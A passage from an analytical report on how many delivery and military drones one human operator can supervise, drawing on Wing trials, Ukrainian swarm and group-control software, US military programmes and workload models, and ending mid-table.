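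1. The software assigns the order to a drone and plans a route.
2. The system checks the drone's health, and the drone takes off and flies the route.
3. The drone delivers the package, returns to its "nest" (a site with charging pads) and lands.

The pilot takes no part in these steps and has no joystick, and nobody sees live video from the drones. Instead, the pilot watches the fleet on a map, follows the weather and other air traffic, and responds to alerts. If a drone is sitting badly on its charging pad, someone based nearby moves it.

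Wing's pilots have essentially two commands. They can pause the system, so that no more drones leave, or order drones to land immediately, which they very rarely do.

In bad weather, the pilot reads the new report and pauses the system if conditions are outside the limits. Drones already in the air finish their deliveries and come back.

A pilot can't command a drone that has lost its radio link, so the drone must fly itself. Under Wing's waiver, the control station must alert the pilot, and the drone must fly a preset route to regain contact. If that fails, it follows a set procedure for lost drones.

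Responding to an intruding aircraft takes more thought. In one study, Wing's pilots were told to pause deliveries if a crewed aircraft was below a certain height and either inside or heading for a circle marked on the traffic display. The drone pilot has to predict where the aircraft is going, and an unnecessary pause delays every delivery in the area.

That display relies on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, so it may not show an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The observers required by the waivers can spot such an aircraft. Under the Part 108 proposal, the aircraft would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, which would shift part of the responsibility for avoiding a collision from the drone's operator to a pilot who may not know the drone is there.

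Nearly all of this work is vehicle handling, done for the whole fleet at once. Deciding whether to stop for a helicopter takes judgment in the everyday sense, but it concerns the drones' safety, not anything they have found.

### Six pilots and two sizes of fleet

Earlier experiments were a poor guide to supervising delivery drones. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a group of universities for ASSURE's FAA-funded A26 project, reviewed about 100 papers on supervising several drones. Most of the experiments involved surveillance or search with two to 20 vehicles, and the participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate. None was a field study of the kind of mission companies were planning.

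The universities then developed a delivery scenario in which one person supervises up to 100 drones, and listed 38 things that could go wrong. They dropped a planned experiment with people and tested the scenario with computer models of the supervisor instead. In later modelling at Oregon State University, Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess found that the number of aircraft affected workload only slightly, and that other task demands explained more of it.

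In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas, using the company's own screen and a live display of real air traffic. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 nests. In the second, an average of 76 were in the air, flying from 24 nests.

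Each session had six ten-minute parts, three of them uneventful. In the other three, the pilots faced one approaching aircraft, then two, then a change in the weather. As with the swarm commanders, sensors estimated workload on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload, but these pilots could also wear an eye tracker.

| Average | 10 nests, 27 drones | 24 nests, 31 drones | 24 nests, 76 drones |
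|---|---|---|---|
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as pilots rated it | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

More than doubling the fleet made almost no difference, apparently because pilots mostly watched other air traffic, such as helicopters near Dallas, which doesn't depend on how many drones Wing is flying. The eye tracker recorded that 71% of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays went to this traffic and only 24% to Wing's own drones.

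Before comparing these results with a model, Adams and colleagues had to replace the software's usual assumption that every extra drone adds the same amount of work. They used a curve that flattens out:

*w* = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, monitoring 30 drones is 2.7 times as much work as monitoring one, and monitoring 90 is 3.25 times as much, so tripling the fleet adds only about 20%. With the other tasks included, the model still predicted overload in every condition, and its scores averaged 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one. The predicted score was already nearly 50 points too high with 30 drones, so most of the error can't have come from how the model treated the extra drones.

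This experiment doesn't justify Adams and colleagues' claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Every pilot had the large fleet second, after an hour of practice, which could have hidden a real increase in workload. Several said the first session was harder because they didn't know what to expect. The size of the large fleet also varied between pilots, averaging about 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, for reasons the researchers couldn't find.

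The problems were also mild. The approaching aircraft were not supposed to require a pause, the pilots didn't have to talk to ground staff, and the researchers left out the command to land immediately. The results are good evidence that a trained pilot can watch 60 to 90 reliable drones on a fairly normal day.

### The weather report that pilots missed

The pilots did make one serious kind of mistake, in responding to changes in the weather. About 52 minutes into each session, a researcher replaced the weather report with one that should have made them pause. In the first session, a few characters changed in a line of aviation code, showing that the wind had risen from 12 to 22 knots.

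The answers to the researchers' questions show that in the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused the system about two minutes after the change, and three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes. In the second session, when the new report showed low cloud, only one of the six had not paused it at each of these points.

The high awareness scores don't show this. The pilots were asked whether they expected to change anything in the next few minutes, and for most of the hour the right answer was no. After the weather changed, they got only 5 out of 12 of these questions right in the first session and 10 out of 12 in the second.

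The set-up was partly to blame. The researchers couldn't alter the real conditions shown in Wing's normal weather tools, so they used a plain-text slide instead. The first two pilots had also not been told when to expect a new report. Still, this is the same kind of failure as the one at MIT, where circling aircraft went unnoticed.

A larger fleet makes such a delay more costly even if it doesn't make the pilot any busier. Suppose that each flight lasts ten minutes. To keep 30 drones in the air, the system has to launch three a minute, and in the five minutes and 40 seconds before the second question it would send 17 more into the wind. With 76 in the air, it would send 43. (A wind limit is a number, so software could check each report against it and sound an alarm, or pause the fleet without waiting for the pilot.)

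### When every drone has a problem at once

One pilot can easily handle faults from many drones if the faults happen at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone needs two minutes of the pilot's time once in every ten hours of flying. A hundred drones then produce ten faults an hour, which take up 20 minutes. The pilot is busy a third of the time, well below the 70% at which performance dropped in other experiments.

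A storm does not spread itself out like that. Nor does a network failure or the loss of satellite positioning, because each can affect every drone in the area within seconds. An average hour therefore says little about how many drones one person can supervise. The worst few minutes matter more, and they depend on how many drones need the pilot individually:

*N* = *T* / (*p* × *s*)

*N* is the largest fleet the pilot can deal with, *T* is the time available, *p* is the share of drones that need a separate decision, and *s* is how long each decision takes. If the pilot has five minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds:

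| Share of drones that need the pilot | Largest fleet |
|---|---|
| All | 10 |
| One in ten | 100 |
| One in 50 | 500 |

The same pilot can therefore supervise ten drones or 500, depending on what share of them needs a person when something goes wrong across the whole fleet at once. To raise the limit, automation has to reduce that share, not just make ordinary flights smoother.

When a storm arrives slowly, the pilot can pause the whole system. This takes one decision, however many drones there are, and the drones in the air can still get home. If the storm reaches the nests first, some drones have to land elsewhere, and the pilot may have to choose which ones and where. Ground staff then have to collect them. Nobody tested this case in the Wing study, so it is unknown how many drones a pilot could manage in a bad storm.

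The waivers deal with shared failures by requiring flights to stop. Wing must stop as soon as it safely can if a pilot loses two-way contact with any participating observer. Zipline must also stop if satellite positioning fails or an outside aircraft enters the area. These rules keep the pilot's job simple but disrupt deliveries, since one broken phone connection can ground the fleet. So a pilot might be able to supervise 100 drones safely, but fewer if the packages also have to arrive on time.

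### How far the comparison with search goes

Delivery pilots supervised about 76 drones without strain, while operators searching for disaster victims with only 12 self-driving robots missed many of them. The search operators had to identify victims, but that may not explain the whole difference, because much else differed too. Their robots explored an unfamiliar building and sometimes got stuck. Wing's delivery pilots were professionals using a system they knew. ASSURE's delivery scenario assumes familiar surroundings, predictable weather and reliable communications, and each drone has its own errand, so the drones never need to coordinate. Communications may be less reliable for a cargo drone at a war front, which has no target to identify either, because someone may be jamming its radio.

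Research on fighting wildfires at the same university suggests that the mission matters. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. Four is not necessarily the limit, but it is far fewer than 76.

Checking pictures could add a lot to a delivery pilot's work. Suppose the pilot had to look at one picture per delivery, to check that no child or dog was standing under the package. With 76 drones in the air and ten-minute flights, a new picture would arrive about every eight seconds. If each check took eight seconds, the pilot would have no time left to watch for helicopters or read the weather report.

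## Group control of drones in Ukraine and the US search for single-operator software

Wing's drones fly to known addresses, in places where satellite navigation and radio links usually work. Ukrainian units use drones to carry supplies to soldiers at the front, where Russian forces try to jam both. By November 2026, some of these units had software that let one operator send out a group of drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how it works:

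1. The operator marks an area on a map.
2. The software plots a route for every drone in the group, so that they don't collide.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS.
4. The operator follows them all on one screen and can switch between them with a click.
5. In the final minutes, the operator takes over by hand.

This is somewhere between waypoint control and goal-based control. The software chooses the routes, but apparently not which drone does which job.

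According to the ministry, the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that was among the first to use group control regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry credits the software, but doesn't say how many drones each operator had, or whether the battalion also got more drones or crews. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) repeats a regional recruitment office's claim that group control reduces the load on operators, and says each one controls "several" drones. The doubling is promising, but we can't work out from it how many drones one operator can supervise.

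The ministry also doesn't explain why the operator has to take over at the end. One likely reason is that the drop point can change. Soldiers at the front may have moved to better cover, and if a crate lands in the open, someone has to fetch it under fire.

The end of the flight is also when the operator is most likely to lose contact. According to *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, a drone that descends to drop its cargo accurately may lose its control link because the radio signal weakens near the horizon. Losing the link would matter less earlier in the flight, when the drone is flying itself. The Orion unit has started using heavy Vampire drones with satellite control in places where ordinary drones often don't work.

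### Why the last few minutes limit the gain

Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that route-planning software lets one pilot in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, run up to five heavy bomber drones in a mass raid, which used to need one pilot per drone. The targets are 35 to 60 km away, and the flight takes over 25 minutes each way. The pilot connects to each drone for a few minutes to line up its strike.

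Suppose lining up a strike takes four minutes and the flight takes 25 minutes each way. Each bomber then needs the pilot for four of every 54 minutes, if we ignore time on the ground.

| Bombers | Strikes per hour | Time the pilot is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 37% |
| 9 | 10 | 67% |
| 13 | 14.4 | 96% |
| 20 | 15 | 100% |

A pilot who needs four minutes per strike can line up at most 15 an hour, so after about 13 bombers, extra ones only wait. (The fan-out formula gives the same limit, 50/4 + 1 = 13.5.) A better autopilot for the long flight can't raise the maximum of 15 strikes an hour. If performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time, as in earlier experiments, the practical limit is nine bombers.

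A pilot could comfortably handle five bombers by this estimate, but the result depends heavily on how long "a few minutes" is. If lining up a strike takes eight minutes, five bombers keep the pilot busy 69% of the time.

The bombers also have to arrive at different times. If all five reached their targets together, the last would wait 16 minutes for its turn, probably within range of enemy fire. Launching them four minutes apart avoids this wait, unless a headwind or a detour makes them arrive closer together.

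The work of ground crews is another limit. In a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, Robert Tollast points out that every Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. If one pilot flies five times as many raids, someone has to prepare five times as many bombs. Automation can add to this work. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned in Euromaidan Press that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people.

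Reconnaissance gains less from automating the flight. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, makes modules that let a small Mavic drone fly to an observation point, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and return by itself. The pilot only turns the camera, so the company says one operator can run several drones. But if someone has to watch the video constantly, the module saves the operator only the flying time. With 35 minutes of watching and, say, five minutes of flight each way, one operator could keep up with at most 45/35, or about 1.3 drones. Running several would require a second person to watch the video, or a mission that needs only occasional glances at it.

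Sine's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. Most of the demand may therefore be for flights where an autopilot frees relatively little of the operator's time.

Ground robots are further behind. Front-line roads are unmarked and full of craters, and robots made by DevDroid, another Ukrainian company, drive themselves only across short stretches where the radio link fails. The operator then takes over again, which leaves little time for a second robot.

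### Three drones, three people

Some Ukrainian units also use strike drones that coordinate with each other. The best-known software for this comes from the company Swarmer. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the drones can set the order of their attacks and adapt to problems such as a low battery. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that if one drone fails, the others take over its objectives. In this report's terms, this is mission-level automation, though for very small groups.

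The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites an officer who says his unit usually sends three drones, often one reconnaissance drone and two strike drones against a Russian trench. Other units have used up to eight, and the software has been tested with 25.

The crew is also three people: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. The same mission would take nine people without the software. Defense One (2025) gives the same figures, based on an interview with Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko. They are consistent with ordinary crew sizes, since the Unmanned Systems Forces' *Bomber Crew Operations* (2025) describes a crew of three for one Vampire bomber, and three such crews make nine.

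One drone operator controls three drones, but the fairer ratio counts the whole crew, because the planner and the navigator do work that would otherwise fall to the operator. By that count, the ratio is one drone per person, up from one drone for every three people. With eight drones and the same crew, it would be 2.7 drones per person.

Swarmer's large mission totals don't show that swarms are common, because they probably include missions with single drones. Kupriienko told Defense One that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the company's software, and Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, put the total at over 100,000 since April 2024. The Decoder's figure for the swarm system is much lower, at over a hundred missions.

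Most observers think Ukraine's drone groups aren't swarms. In RUSI's commentary, Tollast writes that Ukraine has not used swarms "on any meaningful scale" and that "single operator, multi-platform" is a better name for what exists. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* also describes the operations as small and adds that early missions overloaded the radio networks. An overloaded network can keep a group small even if the operator could supervise more drones.

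Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms, in which drones act as a group, from salvos, in which many drones follow preplanned routes. By these definitions, Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones are mostly salvos, though people often call any large attack a swarm. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which sent 117 drones against Russian airbases in June 2025, wasn't a swarm either, because its drones didn't act as a group.

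The size of a salvo is almost no guide to how many drones one operator can supervise, because a drone that needs no decisions after launch takes up none of the operator's attention. One person could launch a thousand such drones without supervising any.

### Who finds the target and who approves the attack

In the published descriptions of Swarmer's system, a person approves each attack. The Decoder reports that the operator chooses the target area and authorises the attack after the target is identified. This is management by consent, in which the software works out the details once the operator has agreed.

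The descriptions are less consistent about who identifies the target. According to Cherevko's headline, the drones locate targets autonomously, while Defense One reports that Swarmer is working towards a swarm that detects targets by itself. Fink and Westlake write that the operator assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. They help develop such systems, so they have an interest in presenting the systems as both capable and under human control. But if they are right, the operator still does the judgment task that limited the rescue operators.

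Supervising several drones is easier in these missions because the drones share one target. If two drones bomb the same trench, the operator has to identify only one trench, and adding a third bomber gives the operator no new picture to check. Eight drones searching eight different places would be much more work, since each could find something that needs a decision.

Some of the identification also happens before takeoff. Fink and Westlake stress that someone has to check and update the intelligence before drones enter an area where communications may fail, because there may be little chance to correct it later. The operator then has less to work out during the flight, but the total human work may not have fallen much, because an analyst has done part of it in advance.

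### One operator for a mixed fleet

The U.S. military wants software that lets one person direct aircraft, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers together. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a competition to develop this software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with awards of up to $100 million. DIU (2026) describes it as technology that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines. Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and any company that fails one is eliminated.

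According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, the user could in theory be an ordinary service member without special training. This standard is much harder to meet than that of the DARPA swarm exercises, where the two Raytheon commanders had helped develop the system they used.

The guidance for companies includes sample orders. One is for five craft to move into a formation, and another is for vehicles to stay in place and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a named line.

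The second order takes a few seconds to say, but somebody has to decide whether the thing crossing the line is a threat. If the software decides, the operator is relying on its target recognition. If the operator decides, every vehicle on watch can send a picture to check, and checking them may take much longer than the time saved in giving the order.

The orchestrator must also work when the operator can't reach the vehicles. The guidance requires it to show realistically whether communications are available and what the vehicles are doing, to prevent "false assumptions of control". If the operator loses contact with six boats for ten minutes, the screen can show where they were and where they should be by now, but the operator still has to catch up on what all six have been doing when the link returns.

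On 19 November 2026, the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy official, as saying that the programme is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The report gives no figures for workload, the number of vehicles or how well operators completed their missions. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge ends.

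A related military test, Swarm Forge, better shows what one operator has done in practice. On 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. According to the military's video, the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Auterion's account is more specific, and if it is correct, the test automated the attack but not the identification of targets.

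### Announced ratios and what supports them

In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, Richard Drake writes that most cheap, replaceable drones still have one operator each, and that outside Ukraine a single system typically needs several operators.

Manufacturers promise far higher numbers. Łysoń (2026) reports in *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie* that the American company Swarm Aero says one operator will be able to manage up to 35 of its planned Gamera aircraft. The Gamera has a wingspan of about 22 metres and could replace the Reaper, which now has a basic crew of two. Swarm Aero plans the aircraft's first flight for 2027.

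The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The French defence company Thales has begun flight trials of a system with the same aim, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

| System | What one operator controls | Basis for the claim |
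|---|---|---|
| Swarm Aero's Gamera | Up to 35 large aircraft | Company announcement before the first flight |
| Swarm Aero's Legion software | Several kinds of aircraft and boats | U.S. Navy exercise in 2026 |
| Thales's SwarmMaster | A group of drones | Aim of flight trials |
| Aeronautics | Several drones | Company's account of a demonstration |
| Auterion's software | Four drones | Military test against three simulated tanks |
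| Lasar's Group | Up to five bombers | Reported combat use |
| Swarmer | Usually three drones, sometimes eight | Reported combat use, with two other crew members |

Legion would also run the Gameras, so the Navy exercise gives Swarm Aero's claim some support. The exercise shows that one person can use the software to coordinate different vehicles, but not that one person could manage 35 large armed aircraft sending back pictures and other sensor data.

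A demonstration usually shows that a chosen number of vehicles works, not how many more the operator could have supervised.

In the RUSI commentary, Tollast similarly infers how many drones one operator can supervise from how many one can control. He contrasts a 2007 study, which predicted a limit of five vehicles even with perfect automation, with the 100 that one operator can control today. If he means the MIT model of the air-defence mission, the comparison isn't quite fair, because that model took into account the effects of delays and missed targets. Launching 100 drones at once doesn't disprove the model, because it doesn't show that one operator can respond to all of them when they need attention.

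### What target recognition has changed

Better target recognition could raise the number of vehicles one operator can supervise more than further improvements in navigation would, if it takes over some of the operator's judgment. The technology has changed greatly since the 2011 rescue experiment, in which boxes around possible victims led operators to make more false marks. Tollast notes that YOLO, an object-detection method introduced in 2015, more than doubled the speed of recognition. Nvidia's latest small computers also process almost ten times as much data as the model that made onboard recognition practical around 2015. A drone can now search its own pictures without sending all of them to the ground.

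An operator can't judge how often the software is right from its speed alone, or from the figures Ukrainian developers give. The Fourth Law, which makes a module for interceptor drones, says the module detects Shaheds at twice the distance of the human eye and marks them for the pilot, according to Euromaidan Press. If a pilot would normally spot a Shahed at 500 metres and the distance closes at 50 metres per second, the module gives the pilot 20 seconds instead of ten. The extra time is an advantage, but it comes from detection rather than identification.

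The difference matters because Russia mixes decoys into its attacks. According to Militarnyi, the decoys are partly meant to make defenders use up interceptors on aircraft without warheads. A pilot who spots a decoy earlier must still decide whether to use an interceptor on it.

Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law also says that "auto-capture" makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. Auto-capture generally means that the pilot identifies and selects a target, and the software then keeps the drone on course for it in the last seconds of the attack. A pilot who hits twice as many targets this way is more productive, but isn't necessarily supervising more drones.

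Auto-capture could shorten the manual last stage, though. In the invented bombing example, cutting the pilot's part from four minutes to two would raise the maximum from 15 strikes an hour to 30. Identification would then take up a larger share of the pilot's time on each strike.

Attack drones with more autonomy exist or are in development, but they cost more. Chulyk estimates that a drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a drone that a pilot flies at night with auto-capture. In the United States, DARPA has tested four uncrewed ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Simulated threats are a useful first test, but they may not show whether the vehicles can recognize a camouflaged truck or tell a military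 truck from a civilian one.

Recognition software doesn't yet seem to let one operator run many more drones. Airbus (2026) writes that modern drones can recognise objects with AI, but each aircraft still needs its own operator to steer it, control the payload and watch the flight screen. Airbus had a reason to emphasise this problem, since it was promoting a system to solve it. But its description fits the Ukrainian strike missions, where the software coordinates the drones and the operator still confirms the target.

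How much time target recognition could save depends on whether the operator can stop watching. Suppose a target appears on a drone's camera every ten minutes, and confirming it takes 20 seconds. An operator who has to watch continuously can handle only one drone. If the software finds every target, the operator only has to confirm them and could in principle handle 30 drones. But if the software misses one target in five and that is too many for the mission, the operator has to go back to watching, and nearly all of the saving disappears. The Illinois pilots similarly kept checking the gauges themselves when their alarm missed failures.

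Interceptors may be among the first drones that operators can stop watching, because a Shahed against open sky is easier to distinguish from its surroundings than a soldier under trees. Savanevskyi expects Ukrainian companies to field automatic interceptors soon, and RBC-Ukraine reports that several are developing groups of interceptors that a single pilot can control. But a pilot who has to approve every interception could still face dozens of marked aircraft within a few minutes, some of them decoys.

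## Why capacity levels off: the cases compared

Flying, steering, approving and identifying all take up the operator's limited time. A simple time budget explains much of what happened in the eight cases. Where it does not, something other than a shortage of time limited the operator.

### A budget of seconds

Let each vehicle need *h* seconds of handling and *j* seconds of judgment in every minute, and let the operator have *A* usable seconds per minute. Operator capacity is then:

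*N* = *A* / (*h* + *j*)

Operators in several experiments did worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so 42 seconds is a reasonable value for *A*. The other figures here are invented for illustration. If each vehicle needs 18 seconds of handling and 3 of judgment, one operator can run 42/21 = 2 vehicles. Cutting handling to 3 seconds raises the number to 7, and eliminating handling raises it to 14. After that, a better autopilot makes no difference, and capacity stays at 14 until something shortens the judgment time.

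| Handling per vehicle | Capacity | With half the handling | With half the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 s | 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 s | 7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 0 s | 14 | 14 | 28 |

An operator can't supervise a fraction of an aircraft, but fractional capacities such as 3.5 help show which improvement would raise capacity more. As long as a vehicle takes more handling than judgment, halving the handling helps more. When the two are equal, halving either has the same effect. Once a vehicle takes less handling than judgment, judgment limits capacity more, even though some handling remains.

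The plateau could surprise anyone extrapolating from earlier progress, because the gains seem to speed up just before they stop. Removing the first 15 seconds of handling through software adds five vehicles, and removing the last 3 seconds adds seven. Progress would look smoother if each new version of the software halved the remaining handling time. Capacity would then rise from 2 to 3.5, 5.6, 8, 10.2 and 11.8, gradually approaching 14.

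The 2007 comparison's plateau at four or five vehicles would fit this formula if each aircraft took about 8 to 10 seconds of the operator's time per minute. We can't check this from the comparison because it gives levels of automation but no times.

### Counting targets instead of vehicles

The formula assumes that every vehicle brings its own judgment tasks. That is right for bombers with separate targets, but wrong for ten drones searching a valley that contains three trucks. If *c* possible targets appear per minute and each takes *s* seconds to judge, the operator's load is:

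*Nh* + *cs*

The operator can keep up as long as this is no more than *A*. When the vehicles need no handling and each possible target takes 20 seconds, the 42 usable seconds in each minute are enough for 2.1 possible targets, or 126 an hour, whether six vehicles found them or 60. "Possible targets per hour" is then a better measure of what the operator can do than "vehicles per operator".

False alarms count toward the 126 possible targets the operator can check in an hour. If half of the possible targets are real, the operator confirms 63 an hour. If only one in ten is real, the operator confirms 12 or 13 for the same amount of work.

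False alarms also make the number of vehicles matter again, because an extra camera can produce them even where there is nothing new to find. Let *r* be the number of real targets that appear per minute in the whole area, and *f* the number of false alarms per vehicle per minute. Then *c* = *r* + *Nf*, and the largest number of vehicles is:

*N* = (*A* − *rs*) / (*h* + *fs*)

In a case with 30 real targets an hour, no handling, and one false alarm from each vehicle every ten minutes, the real targets take 10 seconds of every minute and each vehicle's false alarms take 2. The operator can therefore run (42 − 10)/2 = 16 vehicles. Halving the false alarms would double that to 32. In this formula, false alarms take up the operator's time just as handling does, so a poor target recognition program can undo the benefit of a good autopilot. Repeated sightings of one truck have the same effect unless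 the software recognises that it is the same truck.

### Is there a minimum interaction time?

This budget is close to the idea of fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as one divided by "robot attention demand", the share of the operator's time that one robot takes. If a robot takes a quarter of the operator's time, fan-out is four. The time budget gives the same answer if the operator can use all 60 seconds of the minute. But fan-out combines handling and judgment, so it doesn't show when a better autopilot is about to stop helping.

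Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a robot can work alone for longer and still take more of the operator's time. Their example is a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might rarely need new instructions, but writing them could take more time than the operator saves.

If interactions had a minimum length, designers could raise capacity only by making them less frequent. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* reports measurements that seem at first to suggest such a minimum. Groups of eight people raced each other for cash prizes, each using up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. They steered a robot by dragging its goal across the screen. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots could get around small obstacles but not out of dead ends, and planning robots could find a path past any obstacles close enough to sense.

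Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at any moment. They also measured activity time, how long a robot kept making progress after a command. They divided activity time by fan-out to get a figure they call interaction effort.

| Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 14.4 | 2.9 |

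Fan-out more than tripled while interaction effort stayed near 3. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.1, and interaction effort was still 2.7. The better robots seem to have needed an operator's attention less often, but for about as long each time.

This doesn't establish a minimum length for an interaction. Olsen and Wood didn't time the interactions, and they avoid calling their figure a time because so much of an interaction happens in the person's head. The figure also changed with the set-up. It rose by 25 to 46% when a smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze, and it fell from 3.5 to 2.5 when the bouncing robots moved five times as fast. We can conclude only that smarter robots did not make the interactions much shorter with one screen and one way of giving commands. The experiment also doesn't show how short a judgment can be, because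 a robot only had to touch a target and nobody had to identify it.

The speed test shows that an operator can run more vehicles and get less work done. Slow robots take longer to run into trouble, so people kept 4.4 bouncing robots going at the lowest speed and only 1.6 at the highest. But the slow robots covered less ground in total, since multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives about 13 units of distance for the slow ones and 24 for the fast ones.

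### What the budget leaves out

Handling time depends on how much time the operator has as well as on the vehicle, although in the formula it is a fixed property of the vehicle. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people use two, four, six or eight robots to fetch objects from a simulated maze. After eight minutes, the maze blew up with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a picture.

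Results were best with four to six robots. Operators collected more objects as the team grew to six, but they lost more robots in the explosion with six or eight than with two or four. The average interaction was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, so longer interactions can't explain the added losses. But operators with more robots less often chose the one that, by the researchers' estimate, most needed them, and a calculation based only on interaction time would miss that error.

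Operators with only two robots used their spare time to change routes and goals when a robot seemed to behave oddly. This made the robots appear to need more attention than they did in larger teams, so calculating capacity from a trial with few robots is risky. When Crandall and Cummings applied the fan-out formula to their own data, its prediction rose almost in step with the number of robots each operator had. Adding waiting times made the predictions steadier but too low. None of the four methods they tried consistently predicted the four to six robots that worked best.

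In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replace the averages with a simulation built from recordings of people at work. The simulation includes how each vehicle behaves with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one they choose. It covers operators who deal with vehicles one at a time, so it doesn't apply to a swarm commander who orders whole groups.

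Operators also need time to catch up with a vehicle that has been working alone. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the biggest reason for an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are, but they don't provide a measurement of it. They add that software that picks the next robot for the operator may slow catching up, because the operator doesn't know why it picked that one. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, treats the time needed to understand a vehicle's situation separately from the time needed to intervene.

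Catching up can slow an operator's judgments even as autonomy removes the handling. In the rescue experiments, marking a victim took 31 seconds when the robots drove themselves and 19 seconds when operators set waypoints. If every judgment slowed in the same proportion, the 3 seconds per minute in the invented example would become 4.9. Removing all the handling would then let one operator supervise between eight and nine vehicles instead of 14.

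The formula also assumes that operators know what needs doing. In the MIT air-defence experiment, problems that the operator hadn't noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator wasn't working on anything else at the time. By the formula, those operators had seconds to spare. (Some may have been busier than they looked, because the researchers tracked their activity through mouse clicks, and a person studying the screen doesn't click.)

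Averages also obscure the effect of recovery work. An automatic system that fails once every half hour and takes 90 seconds to fix adds an average of only 3 seconds of work per minute. But those 90 seconds come all at once, and with 2.1 possible targets arriving each minute, about three would be waiting by the end.

Judgment time might also shrink under pressure. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots finished a task sooner when a second task appeared on the other monitor soon after they started, and inferred that the pilots were making more effort. The evidence is weak because the analysis included only tasks that overlapped. A second task can arrive late in the first only if the first is long, so some of this correlation would appear even if pilots never sped up.

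Finally, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* suggests that the variety of an operator's tasks may matter more than the number of vehicles. Ten similar tasks, for example, may be easier than five different ones. Olsen and Goodrich similarly expect operators to lose time adjusting to robots with different abilities. If they are right, one person may be able to supervise fewer vehicles in a mixed fleet than in a uniform one with the same autonomy.

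### The eight cases side by side

The numbers in this table come from different missions with different standards, and several are only the largest number that anyone tried.

| Case | What software did | What the operator still did | Vehicles per operator | What limited the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois pilots | Steered between targets | Searched the ground, inspected targets, watched gauges | 2 for assigned targets, 1 for finding nine in ten bunkers | Looking at camera pictures |
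| Four-aircraft experiments | Flew routes, proposed responses or fired weapons | Approved or vetoed, changed plans | Usually 4, the most tested | Unnoticed problems and bursts of events |
| Tomahawk missiles | Flew and navigated | Chose missiles for new targets | 12, with worse results at 16 | Comparing missiles and reading messages |
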